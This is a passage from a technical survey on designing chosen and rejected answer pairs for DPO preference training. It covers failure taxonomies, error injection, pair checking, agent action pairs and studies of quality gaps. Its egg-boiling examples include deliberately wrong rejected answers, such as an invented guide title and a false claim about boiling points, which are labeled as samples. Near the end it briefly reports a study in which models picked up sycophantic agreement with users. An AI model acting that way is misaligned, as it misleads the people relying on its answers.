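| Agreement with a false premise | The answer accepts a false statement in the prompt | Explaining why eggs cook faster in the mountains, after the user claims that they do | Giving a wrong boiling time when the user claimed nothing |

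Misquoting a real cookbook is also a failure, but it should be named separately from inventing one. A checker can catch an invented book by searching a library catalogue, but has to open the real book to catch a misquotation.

Some definitions are precise enough for a program to apply. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) works with a customer-service agent, a language model that handles a request in many steps by calling software tools. A program sorts the agent's failed attempts into five types. The first four are fetching the same data twice, getting an error from a tool, using up the 50 allowed steps, and stalling, which Tang defines as three or more turns in a row that only read data, after the first 30% of the steps. The fifth type, "strategy error", covers any low-scoring attempt with none of these symptoms. This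 leftover group is not yet a named failure, because a writer couldn't tell from the label what to put in a rejected answer.

### Setting the share of each failure

The simplest scheme gives every failure an equal share of the pairs. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He et al., 2026) did this with five error types. A developer who has counted failures in the model's output can instead set the shares by frequency, then raise them for the more harmful failures. If a model breaks format instructions in 10% of its answers and invents sources in 2%, frequency alone would give format failures five times as many pairs, although an invented source usually does more damage.

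The share of each failure also determines what the rejected answers have in common. Hossain and Karmaker built their rejected answers from three error types. An omission leaves out correct items, a false positive adds incorrect ones, and a replacement swaps correct items for incorrect ones. Omissions make the rejected list shorter than the chosen one, so a dataset full of them could just teach the model to write longer lists. False positives have the opposite effect. Replacements leave the length about the same, which is why Hossain and Karmaker gave them the largest share for every list.

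| List | Average number of correct items | Replacement | Omission | False positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing pairs | 8.0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Conflicting pairs | 2.2 | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Only in the first text | 20.0 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Only in the second text | 18.6 | 55% | 30% | 15% |

They also limited each omission or false positive to a quarter of the number of items in the correct list, or to one item if that was more. A 20-item list could therefore gain or lose up to five items, and a two-item list only one.

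These shares balance length better for some lists than for others. If every omission removes one item and every false positive adds one, the effects cancel exactly for agreeing pairs, and the difference for unique clauses is less than 1% of the list. For conflicting pairs, the rejected list is on average 0.25 items longer than the chosen one, which is more than a tenth of a list of only about two items. A model could therefore lower its loss a little on conflicting pairs by writing shorter lists.

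The three types are also coarser than the six groups found in Gemma's errors. A wrong match, a missed counterpart and a confused relation can all appear as false positives. A developer who wanted to fix only missed counterparts would need to give them their own type and share.

### Four ways to produce the rejected answer

The table shows four methods applied to the egg prompt from the first section, "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? Answer in one sentence." The targeted failure is answering in more than one sentence.

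| Route | Rejected answer | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the model's own failure | A two-sentence answer sampled from the model | The same answer with its sentences joined |
| Inject an error | A correct answer that an editor has split into two sentences | The correct answer before the edit |
| Alter the instruction | A good answer to the prompt without "Answer in one sentence" | A good answer to the full prompt |
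| Filter a weaker model's answers | A small model's answer that runs to two sentences | A good answer to the full prompt |

The main advantage of repairing the model's own answer is that the rejected answer contains a mistake the model made in its own words, so training lowers the probability of text it would otherwise write. CLAIR used this method. For a targeted pair, the editor receives the failed answer and the failure's definition, and removes only that failure.

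The drawback of using real answers is that they often have several faults. If the editor fixes them all, the pair no longer isolates one failure. If the editor fixes only the named failure, training raises the probability of an answer that still has the other faults. The developer can discard such cases, but this takes more sampling. If 4% of a model's answers show the failure and half of those have another fault, only 2% of the samples are usable, so each pair takes about 50 samples. Some failures also can't be fixed with a small edit. For example, when an answer accepts a false premise, every later sentence may depend on it.

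Error injection works in the other direction, turning a correct answer into a faulty one. It gives the developer the most control, because they know the type and location of the error from the start and the rest of the text stays the same. They can also make a failure any share of the pairs, even if it rarely appears in samples. RISE and SeaPO, which later sections compare with generic pairs, both rely on injected errors. But an editor may invent a mistake the model would never make, and training then lowers the probability of text the model was already unlikely to write.

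Hossain and Karmaker made their injected errors more plausible by taking the incorrect items from the two texts being compared. In a list of conflicts, they inserted a pair of clauses that agree. In a list of clauses unique to one text, they inserted a clause that has a counterpart in the other. Both are easy mistakes to make, and they are harder to spot than a clause from an unrelated article would be.

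The third route uses a good answer to the wrong question. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), which trains language models to judge answers, a model receives an instruction and an ordinary answer to it. The model writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning, then answers that one as well as it can. This second answer becomes the rejected answer to the original instruction. For the egg prompt, the modified instruction might ask about a runny yolk. A good answer to that, "Boil it for about six minutes", would leave the yolk too soft for someone who wants it firm.

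An answer generated from an altered prompt can be fluent, confident and well organised, so a model can't reject it just for being badly written. This method suits failures of attention, such as missing a word in the question or ignoring a constraint. To target a particular failure, the developer has to choose the alteration rather than leave it to the model. Deleting one constraint from the prompt, for example, gives a candidate for "ignored constraint", although the new answer may happen to obey the constraint anyway. Altering the prompt seems unlikely to produce an invented source reliably. The rejected answer is also written from scratch, so it will usually differ from the chosen one in other ways besides the failure.

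A weaker model can produce many mistakes with little effort, so nobody has to invent them. Hossain and Karmaker ran LLaMA-3.2-1B, a very small model, on their extraction task and compared its lists with the correct ones. A list could become a rejected answer if it was not empty, showed one of the three error types and was close to the correct list in size. Where no list qualified, they injected the assigned error into the correct list, or a replacement error if the assigned one was impossible to create. If this failed too, they dropped the example.

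The filter makes these pairs targeted. Cai and colleagues also used smaller models' failures as rejected answers, but they accepted any program that failed a test. A weaker model's mistakes may still differ from those of the model in training, so the developer should compare them with the failures collected in the first step.

### Checking each pair

In a finished pair, the named failure should appear in the rejected answer but not in the chosen one, and the rejected answer should contain no other failure that the chosen answer lacks. The two answers should also match in length and style.

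The test for a named failure depends on how the failure is defined. A short program can detect a failure defined by sentence count. Detecting an invented source requires a search, and catching agreement with a false premise requires a checker that has the correct fact. The checker can be a person or a language model with the definition in its prompt.

A checker is more likely to find unintended failures in the rejected answer if they have the full list of definitions and don't know which failure the writer intended. A checker who expects an invented source may find it and overlook a wrong date in the next sentence. The chosen answer needs the same check, because if both answers cite books that don't exist, the pair can't teach the model to avoid invented sources and may teach it to prefer fake titles that sound better.

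For repaired and injected answers, a program can list every word that differs between the two texts. If anything has changed outside the intended location, the pair goes back to the writer. This test doesn't work for answers written independently, because almost every word may differ. For those pairs, the developer can only compare general features such as length, layout and tone. Liu and colleagues' length filter is one such test.

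Because no checker is perfect, the share of bad pairs in the final data also depends on the quality of the drafts. Suppose a checker passes 95% of good pairs and 10% of bad ones. If 800 of 1,000 drafts are good, it passes 760 good pairs and 20 bad ones, so 2.6% of the final data is bad. If only 500 are good, it passes 475 good pairs and 50 bad ones, so 9.5% is bad. Improving the instructions to the writer can therefore help as much as improving the checker. Pairs that all pass can still share a misleading pattern, which only an audit of the whole dataset would reveal.

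### One prompt with three rejected answers

This example combines the three failures defined earlier. The prompt is "Water boils hotter in the mountains, so how much sooner will my eggs be done there? Answer in two sentences and name a source." The premise is false because water boils at a lower temperature at altitude.

Suppose the model's own answer corrects the premise and names a real source but takes three sentences. An editor joins the first two and gets this chosen answer:

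> Your eggs will take longer, because water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. The US Department of Agriculture covers the subject in its guide *High Altitude Cooking*.

The model's original answer is the rejected answer in one pair. An editing model writes the other two rejected answers by adding errors to the chosen answer.

| Field | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure name | Invented source | Ignored constraint | Agreement with a false premise |
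| Rejected answer | Your eggs will take longer, because water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. The US Department of Agriculture covers the subject in its guide *Mountain Egg Timing*. | Your eggs will take longer. Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. The US Department of Agriculture covers the subject in its guide *High Altitude Cooking*. | Your eggs will cook faster, because water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains. The US Department of Agriculture covers the subject in its guide *High Altitude Cooking*. |
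| Location | Title in the second sentence | Full stop after "longer" | "cook faster" and "higher" in the first sentence |
| Method | Error injection | Model's own answer, with its repair as the chosen answer | Error injection |
| Check result | Pass. No such guide exists. 29 words, against 29 in the chosen answer. | Pass. Three sentences. 28 words against 29. | Pass on the second draft. 29 words against 29. |

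The two answers in pair 1 share their first 26 words and differ only in the title of the guide. Both cite a source, so the pair doesn't discourage citing in general.

Pair 3 needs two changes to produce one failure. If the editing model had changed only "lower" to "higher", the answer would claim that hotter water cooks eggs more slowly, which is a different mistake. In the first draft, the model had also changed "covers the subject" to "confirms this". That attributed a false claim to a real guide, which is a second failure, so the checker returned the draft. The second draft restored "covers the subject".

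A real dataset would spread the three failures over many prompts, because a model trained on this prompt alone could lower its loss by memorising the title of one guide.

### SaFeR-ToolKit: from seed errors to a large dataset

Writing and checking thousands of rejected answers is expensive. Xu and colleagues reduced the cost by training a model to produce them. They wanted vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Before answering, their model writes a series of named reasoning steps, which might describe the image, assess the user's intent, and decide whether to refuse. Xu and colleagues call these steps virtual tools, although they are only text and run no outside software.

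They defined five ways in which this reasoning can go wrong.

| Error type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Omitted tool | The model skips a step that a safe or correct answer needs |
| Inappropriate tool | The model uses a step that doesn't fit the task |
| Mismatched tool | The step's name promises one kind of analysis but its text contains another |
| False content | The step contains invented or incorrect information about the image or context |
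| Broken chain | Consecutive steps contradict each other or don't connect |

Google's Gemini-3.0-Pro rewrote the reasoning and answer in each of 3,000 good examples to contain one of the five types of error, chosen at random with equal probability. At this stage, every rejected answer was an edited version of a good one and had a named failure.

They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to imitate these 3,000 answers instead of using them as DPO data. They then had it write a rejected answer for every prompt in the DPO set, which produced 18,654 pairs. The imitator started from the same model as one of the two they later trained, so its wording should be fairly close to that model's own, which is an advantage over using Gemini's text directly.

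But the second stage allowed much less control. The small model received only the prompt, without the chosen answer or an assigned error type, so its rejected answers are new texts rather than edits, and nobody recorded which failure each one was meant to show. The model might have produced one type of error far more often than the others, or several in the same answer, and the procedure has no step to check for this. If the developers had given the small model the good answer and an error type, they would have kept the labels and could then have filtered its output as Hossain and Karmaker did with LLaMA's.

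DPO on these pairs improved both models. Each score below is the percentage of answers that a GPT-5-mini judge gave top marks, averaged over five safety benchmarks.

| Model and training | Safety | Helpfulness | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, supervised fine-tuning | 65.9 | 50.4 | 58.0 |
| 3B, fine-tuning and DPO | 70.8 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 73.2 | 61.6 | 66.8 |
| 7B, fine-tuning and DPO | 77.0 | 73.2 | 77.9 |

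The benefit persisted after further reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored 80.8 for helpfulness with the DPO stage and 76.1 without it. Average scores on general tests of image understanding fell by about half a point or less during DPO.

It is unclear how much of this came from the five error types. The DPO stage also gave the model about three times as many good answers to learn from as the 6,000 examples used in fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues didn't train a version with generic rejected answers, or one that continued fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone.

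### What the extraction pairs achieved

Hossain and Karmaker compared DPO with fine-tuning on the correct answers, and fine-tuning worked much better. They trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, separately for each list. The table shows F1 scores for the largest, Qwen-3-8B. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. The baseline is the best of three ways of prompting the model without extra training.

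| List | Baseline | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing pairs | 40.7 | 46.3 | 60.0 |
| Conflicting pairs | 22.7 | 18.6 | 50.8 |
| Only in the first text | 63.7 | 65.8 | 79.3 |
| Only in the second text | 64.5 | 67.2 | 81.5 |

DPO improved the lists of agreeing pairs for all four models and the lists of unique clauses in seven of eight cases, but the lists of conflicting pairs got worse for three of the four models. For Qwen-3-8B, part of that drop comes from the choice of baseline. The untrained model scored 22.7 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and 18.5 with a plain prompt, which is almost the same as its score after DPO.

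Hossain and Karmaker suggest that pairs differing in only a few items give too weak a signal to correct those items. The models' low starting scores may also matter. A model that finds few real conflicts and reports many false ones hasn't yet learned the task, and a rejected list with one wrong item doesn't show how to do it. Cai and colleagues similarly argue that a model without the basic skill learns more from cruder contrasts. DPO also used a fortieth of the fine-tuning learning rate, so it probably changed the models less.

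These results show that a carefully balanced set of targeted pairs is a poor substitute for correct examples when the model can't yet do the task. The experiment included no generic pairs, so it can't show whether controlling the errors helped or hurt.

### Pairing an agent's actions

An agent may take dozens of actions before it fails, and most of them may be fine. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, therefore builds pairs from single actions rather than whole attempts. His agent fills in web forms. A checking program marks each action as a pass or a fail and stores the agent's goal, the page address and a fingerprint of the page's contents.

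The developer searches these records for two attempts that reached the same page with the same goal and then took different actions. The page and the goal form the prompt. The action that passed becomes the chosen answer, and the one that failed becomes the rejected answer. In Verma's example, the goal calls for high priority, so the chosen action sets the priority field to "High" and the rejected action sets it to "Low". The comparison excludes the agent's earlier actions.

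If the developer paired whole attempts instead, DPO would lower the probability of every action in the failed attempt, including the correct ones. Verma says this reduces the success rate by about 6.5%, a figure he takes from work on another method, TGPO. His chapter gives no results for his own pairs.

Tang's code pairs every passing action at a page with every failing one. Five passing and four failing actions would produce 20 pairs about a single decision, so a page the agent visits often could dominate the data. Tang avoids this by keeping at most five pairs per task.

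Two conversations with a customer rarely reach exactly the same state, so Tang uses a looser match. For each failed attempt, a program searches successful attempts at the same task for a point where the agent was dealing with the same customer or booking and had the same kind of goal. The details known at the two points must also overlap by at least 40%. If no such point has a different next action, the program compares the two conversations message by message, checking only the speaker and the first 50 characters, until they differ.

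In this second method, the program then drops a pair if any earlier action in the successful attempt was wrong according to the benchmark's annotations, or if the supposedly bad action was right. It also drops pairs whose two actions are identical or more than 80% similar as text. The similarity rule would exclude many good targeted pairs, since two tool calls that differ only in one booking number are nearly identical as text.

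The procedure yielded 161 pairs for Qwen3.5-9B. Tang had already raised the agent's average reward on 375 customer-service tasks from 0.304 to 0.338 by adding a planning guide to its prompt and ranking its possible tool calls. DPO then raised it to 0.355. Compared with the planning guide alone, 40 airline and retail tasks improved and 25 got worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twelve. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because Tang tried 16 DPO configurations and the pairs came from attempts at the same benchmark's tasks.

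In an early version of Tang's work, the training prompts omitted the planning guide that the agent used in operation, and the agent's performance fell after DPO. The prompt in a pair should therefore match the one the model will see in deployment. Tang also found that the configurations that helped kept the chosen action more probable than it was under the reference model. When that action became less probable, the agent lost earlier abilities, even though the margin between chosen and rejected actions was larger.

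*EvoCUA* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that operates a computer, and adds a second kind of pair. The first kind pairs the wrong action with a corrected one. The second starts from the screen that appears after the mistake. In the chosen answer the agent reflects on what went wrong, and in the rejected one it continues blindly. These pairs give the model examples of how to recover from a mistake, which the first kind lacks.

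These methods need both a successful and a failed attempt, but *Agentic-DPO* (2026) needs only an expert's attempt. At each step, it samples several actions from the model in training and removes those that it can't parse or that amount to the same decision as the expert's. From the rest, it selects one that the model is likely to take and uses it as the rejected answer, with the expert's action as the chosen one. It samples again in each round of training, so the rejected actions reflect the model's current behavior. But an action can differ from the expert's and still be right. For example, the model might look up a booking by the customer's name instead of the booking number. To make targeted pairs this way, a developer would still have to confirm that each rejected action is wrong and name the failure it shows.

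## How good the chosen and rejected answers need to be

A developer who can produce rejected answers with specific failures still has to decide how bad to make them and how much effort to put into the chosen answers. Published findings conflict. In some experiments, the results depended almost entirely on the quality of the chosen answers. In others, a model improved even when the chosen answers were no better than its own, as long as the rejected ones were worse. Researchers also disagree about whether a wide quality gap, meaning a large difference in overall score between the two answers, helps or hurts.

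Three of the main studies started from the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which makes them easier to compare. The Allen Institute for AI made this model by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, without preference training. Most of the scores below come from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. An AlpacaEval 2 score is the percentage of questions on which a language model judge prefers the trained model's answer to a reference answer, corrected for length.

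### Varying one answer at a time

Pan and colleagues used 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts with five answers each, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. They ran one series of DPO runs that kept the best answer as the chosen one and varied only the rejected answer, and another that kept the worst answer as the rejected one and varied only the chosen answer. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2.

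| Quality of the varied answer | Score when the rejected answer varies | Score when the chosen answer varies |
|---|---|---|
| Best | – | 36.5 |
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Worst | 36.5 | – |

Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen answer added up to 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer added at most 2.9. They conclude that the chosen answer largely determines the result. Worse rejected answers still helped somewhat. Pairing the best answer with the worst one beat pairing it with the second-best on all five benchmarks they ran. The difference was 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

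The contrast between the two series is also much weaker outside AlpacaEval. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 2.9 points, and worsening the rejected answer from high to worst added 2.2. On a smaller dataset of 4,603 Open Assistant prompts, the same two changes added 2.4 and 0.3 points, so the chosen answer clearly mattered more there.

Improving the chosen answer while the rejected one stays the same also widens the gap. To separate the effect of the gap from that of better chosen answers, Pan and colleagues replaced only the rejected answers. Widening the average gap in reward score from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the AlpacaEval score from 31.6 to 33.0. With a second set of chosen answers, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score from 28.4 to 29.2. Better chosen answers added 7.1 and 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant.

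He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, also found a large effect of absolute quality. They collected answers from 17 open models, had a language model score them from 0 to 9, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on 30,000 pairs at a time. Training on pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or 9 gave a benchmark average 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less, although the gaps between chosen and rejected scores were similar in both groups. Some of that difference may come from the prompts, because a prompt whose chosen answer scores only 6 is probably harder or vaguer than one whose chosen answer scores 9. Adding the high-score rule to a pipeline that already used better scoring and moderate gaps improved results by 1.36 points.

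### When rejected answers stop mattering

There is a setting in which the rejected answers should have almost no effect. Suppose the chosen answers stay fixed, while the developer keeps sampling new rejected answers from the model as it trains. If $\beta$ is small, every pair has a gradient weight of about one half. The average push from the rejected answers is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

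The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of the sum is zero. Pan and colleagues show that this leaves ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Their experiment supports this. On the UltraFeedback prompts, further fine-tuning on the best answers gave an AlpacaEval score of 35.8, and DPO with freshly sampled rejected answers gave 37.6. On Open Assistant, the scores were 18.7 and 19.0.

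The cancellation requires an unselected sample of the model's answers. If the developer keeps only samples that show a named failure $F$, the same calculation gives a different result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, F)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(F \mid x)$$

Here $P_\theta(F \mid x)$ is the total probability that the model commits the failure on this prompt. The rejected answers now lower that total, however the failure is worded. Selecting answers for a low overall score works the same way, except that $F$ then stands for every kind of bad answer. So the model does learn something from rejected answers that a developer has selected for a reason, at least while training continues to use fresh samples.

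### Why the worst of many answers is a poor choice

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that when they paired the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one, drawing more samples often made the trained model worse, even though it ought to improve the pair.

The team started with four models, two based on Llama-3-8B and two on Mistral-7B. Each model wrote 200 answers to every prompt, and a reward model scored them. For each prompt, the team picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They then trained each of the four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 trained models.

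They repeated the most useful pairings with 400 answers per prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.75 on AlpacaEval 2 before this training.

| Rejected answer | Score, highest answer chosen | Score, chosen answer 2 deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| 2 deviations below the mean | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| 1 deviation below | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| At the mean | 48.21 | 46.79 |
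| 1 deviation above | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| 2 deviations above | 28.42 | – |

Xiao and colleagues recommend a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean, but when the chosen answer is the highest-scoring one, any rejected answer from the mean down to that point works about equally well. Results are clearly worse only when the rejected answer is nearly as good as the chosen one or is the worst of all 400. With the same chosen answers, changing the rejected answer moved the score by more than 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that rejected answers matter little. Pan and colleagues may have seen a smaller effect because their five answers per prompt included neither extreme.

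The expected lowest score falls as the sample grows. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of a large number $n$ of answers has an expected score of about $\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$. For small samples, this approximation overstates how far the lowest score is from the mean, so the table gives more exact averages, along with the AlpacaEval scores for pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

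| Answers per prompt | Average position of the lowest, in deviations below the mean | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 45.23 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 46.88 |
| 60 | 2.3 | 42.98 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 42.01 |

The lowest-scoring of five answers is an ordinary poor answer. An answer three or more standard deviations below the mean turns up about once in 740 samples, so making it less probable does little to improve the model's usual behaviour. It may also be so obviously bad that the model learns only to tell it apart from the chosen answer. Xiao and colleagues tracked training loss on six datasets. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gave the lowest loss but produced a worse model than more moderate pairs. The researchers interpret this as overfitting.

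They also offer a mathematical reason, that the loss saturates when the gap is wide. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) similarly argues that better rejected answers make pairs more informative, because the gradient weight falls towards zero once the model separates the two answers widely. But that weight depends on the model's own implicit rewards, not on the reward model's scores, and it starts out equal for every pair. The argument therefore applies only if the model learns to separate high-gap pairs sooner. This is plausible for glaring faults but may not hold for subtle ones that a judge penalises heavily.

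Results from He and colleagues also favour moderate gaps. On their 10-point scale, pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 beat pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.29 points on average, and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.42. But the large-gap pairs may have done badly partly because of their prompts. Large gaps occur mostly on prompts where answers vary a lot in quality, and He and colleagues found separately that such prompts make worse training data. Pan's swap of rejected answers avoids this problem.

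### Learning from weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO can train a model to give better answers than the ones it learns from, so the quality of the chosen answer doesn't set a ceiling. They think the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the "delta", can teach a model even when both answers are weak.

Their simplest test counts bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per answer. The researchers trained it on answers with only two or three.

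| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards writing three headings. DPO taught it to prefer more headings to fewer, and the model kept adding them until almost every word was a heading. In the control, where the chosen and rejected answers had equal numbers of headings, training barely changed anything, so the effect came from the difference in number.

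The result also limits a theorem by Pan and colleagues, which states that DPO can't raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in the preference data. The theorem would hold if training on one answer didn't affect the others, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, and here the model's answers moved far outside the range of its data. In targeted pairs, one controlled difference can therefore have a very strong effect, but a preference for more of something doesn't specify how much is enough.

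The larger experiment used the 271,000 prompts behind Tülu 3, a leading open recipe at the time. The original recipe collected answers from strong models and used GPT-4o to judge them; the judging cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used two small models and no judge. The larger model wrote every chosen answer, and the smaller one wrote every rejected answer. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks.

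| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

The pairs from the 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models matched the original data. On AlpacaEval 2, they raised Tülu from 12.2 to 36.1, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 17.8. Calling that model "weak" is a little misleading for some subjects, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 on a hard mathematics test where Tülu scored 31.2. Tülu's rise to 42.6 on that test could come from imitating a model that is better at mathematics. The Llama pairs give cleaner evidence on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, because the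 model that wrote their chosen answers scored 75.7, slightly below Tülu's 76.0, and training on them still raised Tülu to 81.5.

The researchers then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average gap between chosen and rejected answers, but levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Better chosen answers also stopped helping much once the model that wrote them was about as good as Tülu. Two datasets made Tülu worse. Both used chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from the 32-billion or 14-billion one. In those runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the training was suppressing good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than what Tülu could write.

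They also give a proof for a simple classifier. The difference between two teachers points towards the correct solution on average whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, even if both are worse than the student. The student improves as long as this signal outweighs the part of the teachers' errors that reinforces the student's own errors. With many input dimensions, the errors are usually almost unrelated, so most pairs of teachers work. Language models are far more complicated, and two models from one family can easily share a flaw with the student.

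### Later uses and a recent challenge

Lee and colleagues extended the test to mathematical reasoning. Their student model improved when they trained it to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to a 3-billion-parameter model's, but got worse when they fine-tuned it on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions alone.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a major open release from the Allen Institute for AI, also uses this idea. Its reasoning models are trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on "high-contrast" pairs, then reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave larger gains after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Olmo developers used model size to label pairs and found that these pairs complement judged ones, though neither type was clearly better.

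Choosing the larger model's answer and rejecting the smaller model's is an easy way to label pairs, but some of the labels are wrong. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checks these labels against known correct answers. Only about a fifth of the pairs contained one right answer and one wrong one. Among those, the larger model was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on information search tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks, so about a third of those reasoning pairs had their labels reversed. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on one set of search pairs, with chosen answers from a 7-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from a 3-billion-parameter one, lowered its score by 1.3 points.

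Curci and colleagues found a more general problem with taking all the answers from one larger and one smaller model. They kept the prompts from a preference dataset built with many models and a judge, then regenerated the chosen answers with Qwen3-4B and the rejected ones with Qwen3-0.6B. All six student models improved on average when trained on the original data. When trained on the new pairs, half got worse, and the rest stayed the same or improved much less. Other pairs of models did little better. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the prompts were meant for, the original data raised scores by 4.80 points over four benchmarks, while the datasets that each used one pair of models lowered them by 0.14 on average.

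Their explanation is that two fixed models always differ in style as well as quality. Suppose the larger model shows some feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model in a share $p_r$. If the answers are independent, a rule that looks only at this feature, and guesses when both answers have it or both lack it, picks the chosen answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

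If the larger model writes the chosen answers and uses bullet points in 80% of them, while the smaller model uses them in 30% of the rejected answers, preferring bullet points identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't change this. Using more than two models helps because the model that often uses bullet points no longer writes only chosen answers. Curci and colleagues found that a larger pool of models partly closed the gap for most students, even without a judge.

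This result seriously challenges the claim that delta learning can replace judged data, but it doesn't overturn the original experiments. Most of Curci's student models were smaller than the 7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models Geng and colleagues trained, and several were older, so the benefit may depend on the student model.

Experiments by He and colleagues showed a similar effect with on-policy answers. When both the chosen and rejected answers were a mix of the model's own and other models', the average score on three benchmarks was 29.39. It fell to 23.37 when every chosen answer was the model's own and every rejected one came from another model. The opposite arrangement gave 15.88, slightly below the untrained model's 16.87. This agrees with the drop D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw when they used DPO on their Stronger Preferred pairs.

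Pan and colleagues' runs with freshly sampled rejected answers used the same arrangement and did well. One possible reason is that fresh samples let the pushes on the model's own answers keep cancelling, while a fixed dataset keeps lowering the probability of the same texts. A small share of fixed on-policy answers may also be safe. When the model's own rejected answers made up 10% of the data in Pan and colleagues' experiments, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen answers and from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones.

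### How far the findings agree

Much of the conflict disappears if the chosen answers must reach a minimum quality and the gap between chosen and rejected answers matters mainly above it. In Geng's experiments, that minimum is roughly the level of the model being trained. Chosen answers well below it still helped, but less than their gap would predict. Above it, a larger gap helped up to a point. Pan's results fit the first part of this account. Even low-quality chosen answers, paired with the worst answers, raised Tülu's AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 25.8, and better chosen answers raised it much more.

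They fit the second part less well, because replacing high-quality chosen answers with the best ones still added 5.6 points. AlpacaEval may exaggerate the value of the best answers, because a reward model selected them and a language model judge graded the results. The reward model may have favoured qualities that the judge also scores highly. Geng's plateau comes from an average over 11 benchmarks, most of which have fixed correct answers.

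The studies also measure gaps in different units. Gaps of 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, 2 points on a 10-point scale and two standard deviations of a reward model's scores can't be converted into one another. A gap described as moderate in one study might count as large in another.

None of these experiments settles whether naming failures helps. They all test how bad a rejected answer should be, but none compares different kinds of failure at the same overall quality. Every study treats an answer that scores 5 because it invents a source the same as one that scores 5 because it rambles. The heading test controls a single feature, but it has no comparison with generic pairs. So if a study finds that the quality of rejected answers matters little, the kind of failure could still have a large effect or none.

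The overall quality gap between chosen and rejected answers may hide an important effect of training on them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines delta-learning pairs, including some with chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B. It reports that models can pick up a habit of agreeing with the user from pairs whose content is neutral.

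### The ideal rejected answer in theory

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, approach the question from the other end. They start with the model the developer wants and work out which rejected answers would make DPO produce it. If $\pi^*$ is the desired model and the chosen answers come from the reference model, the rejected answers should follow the distribution

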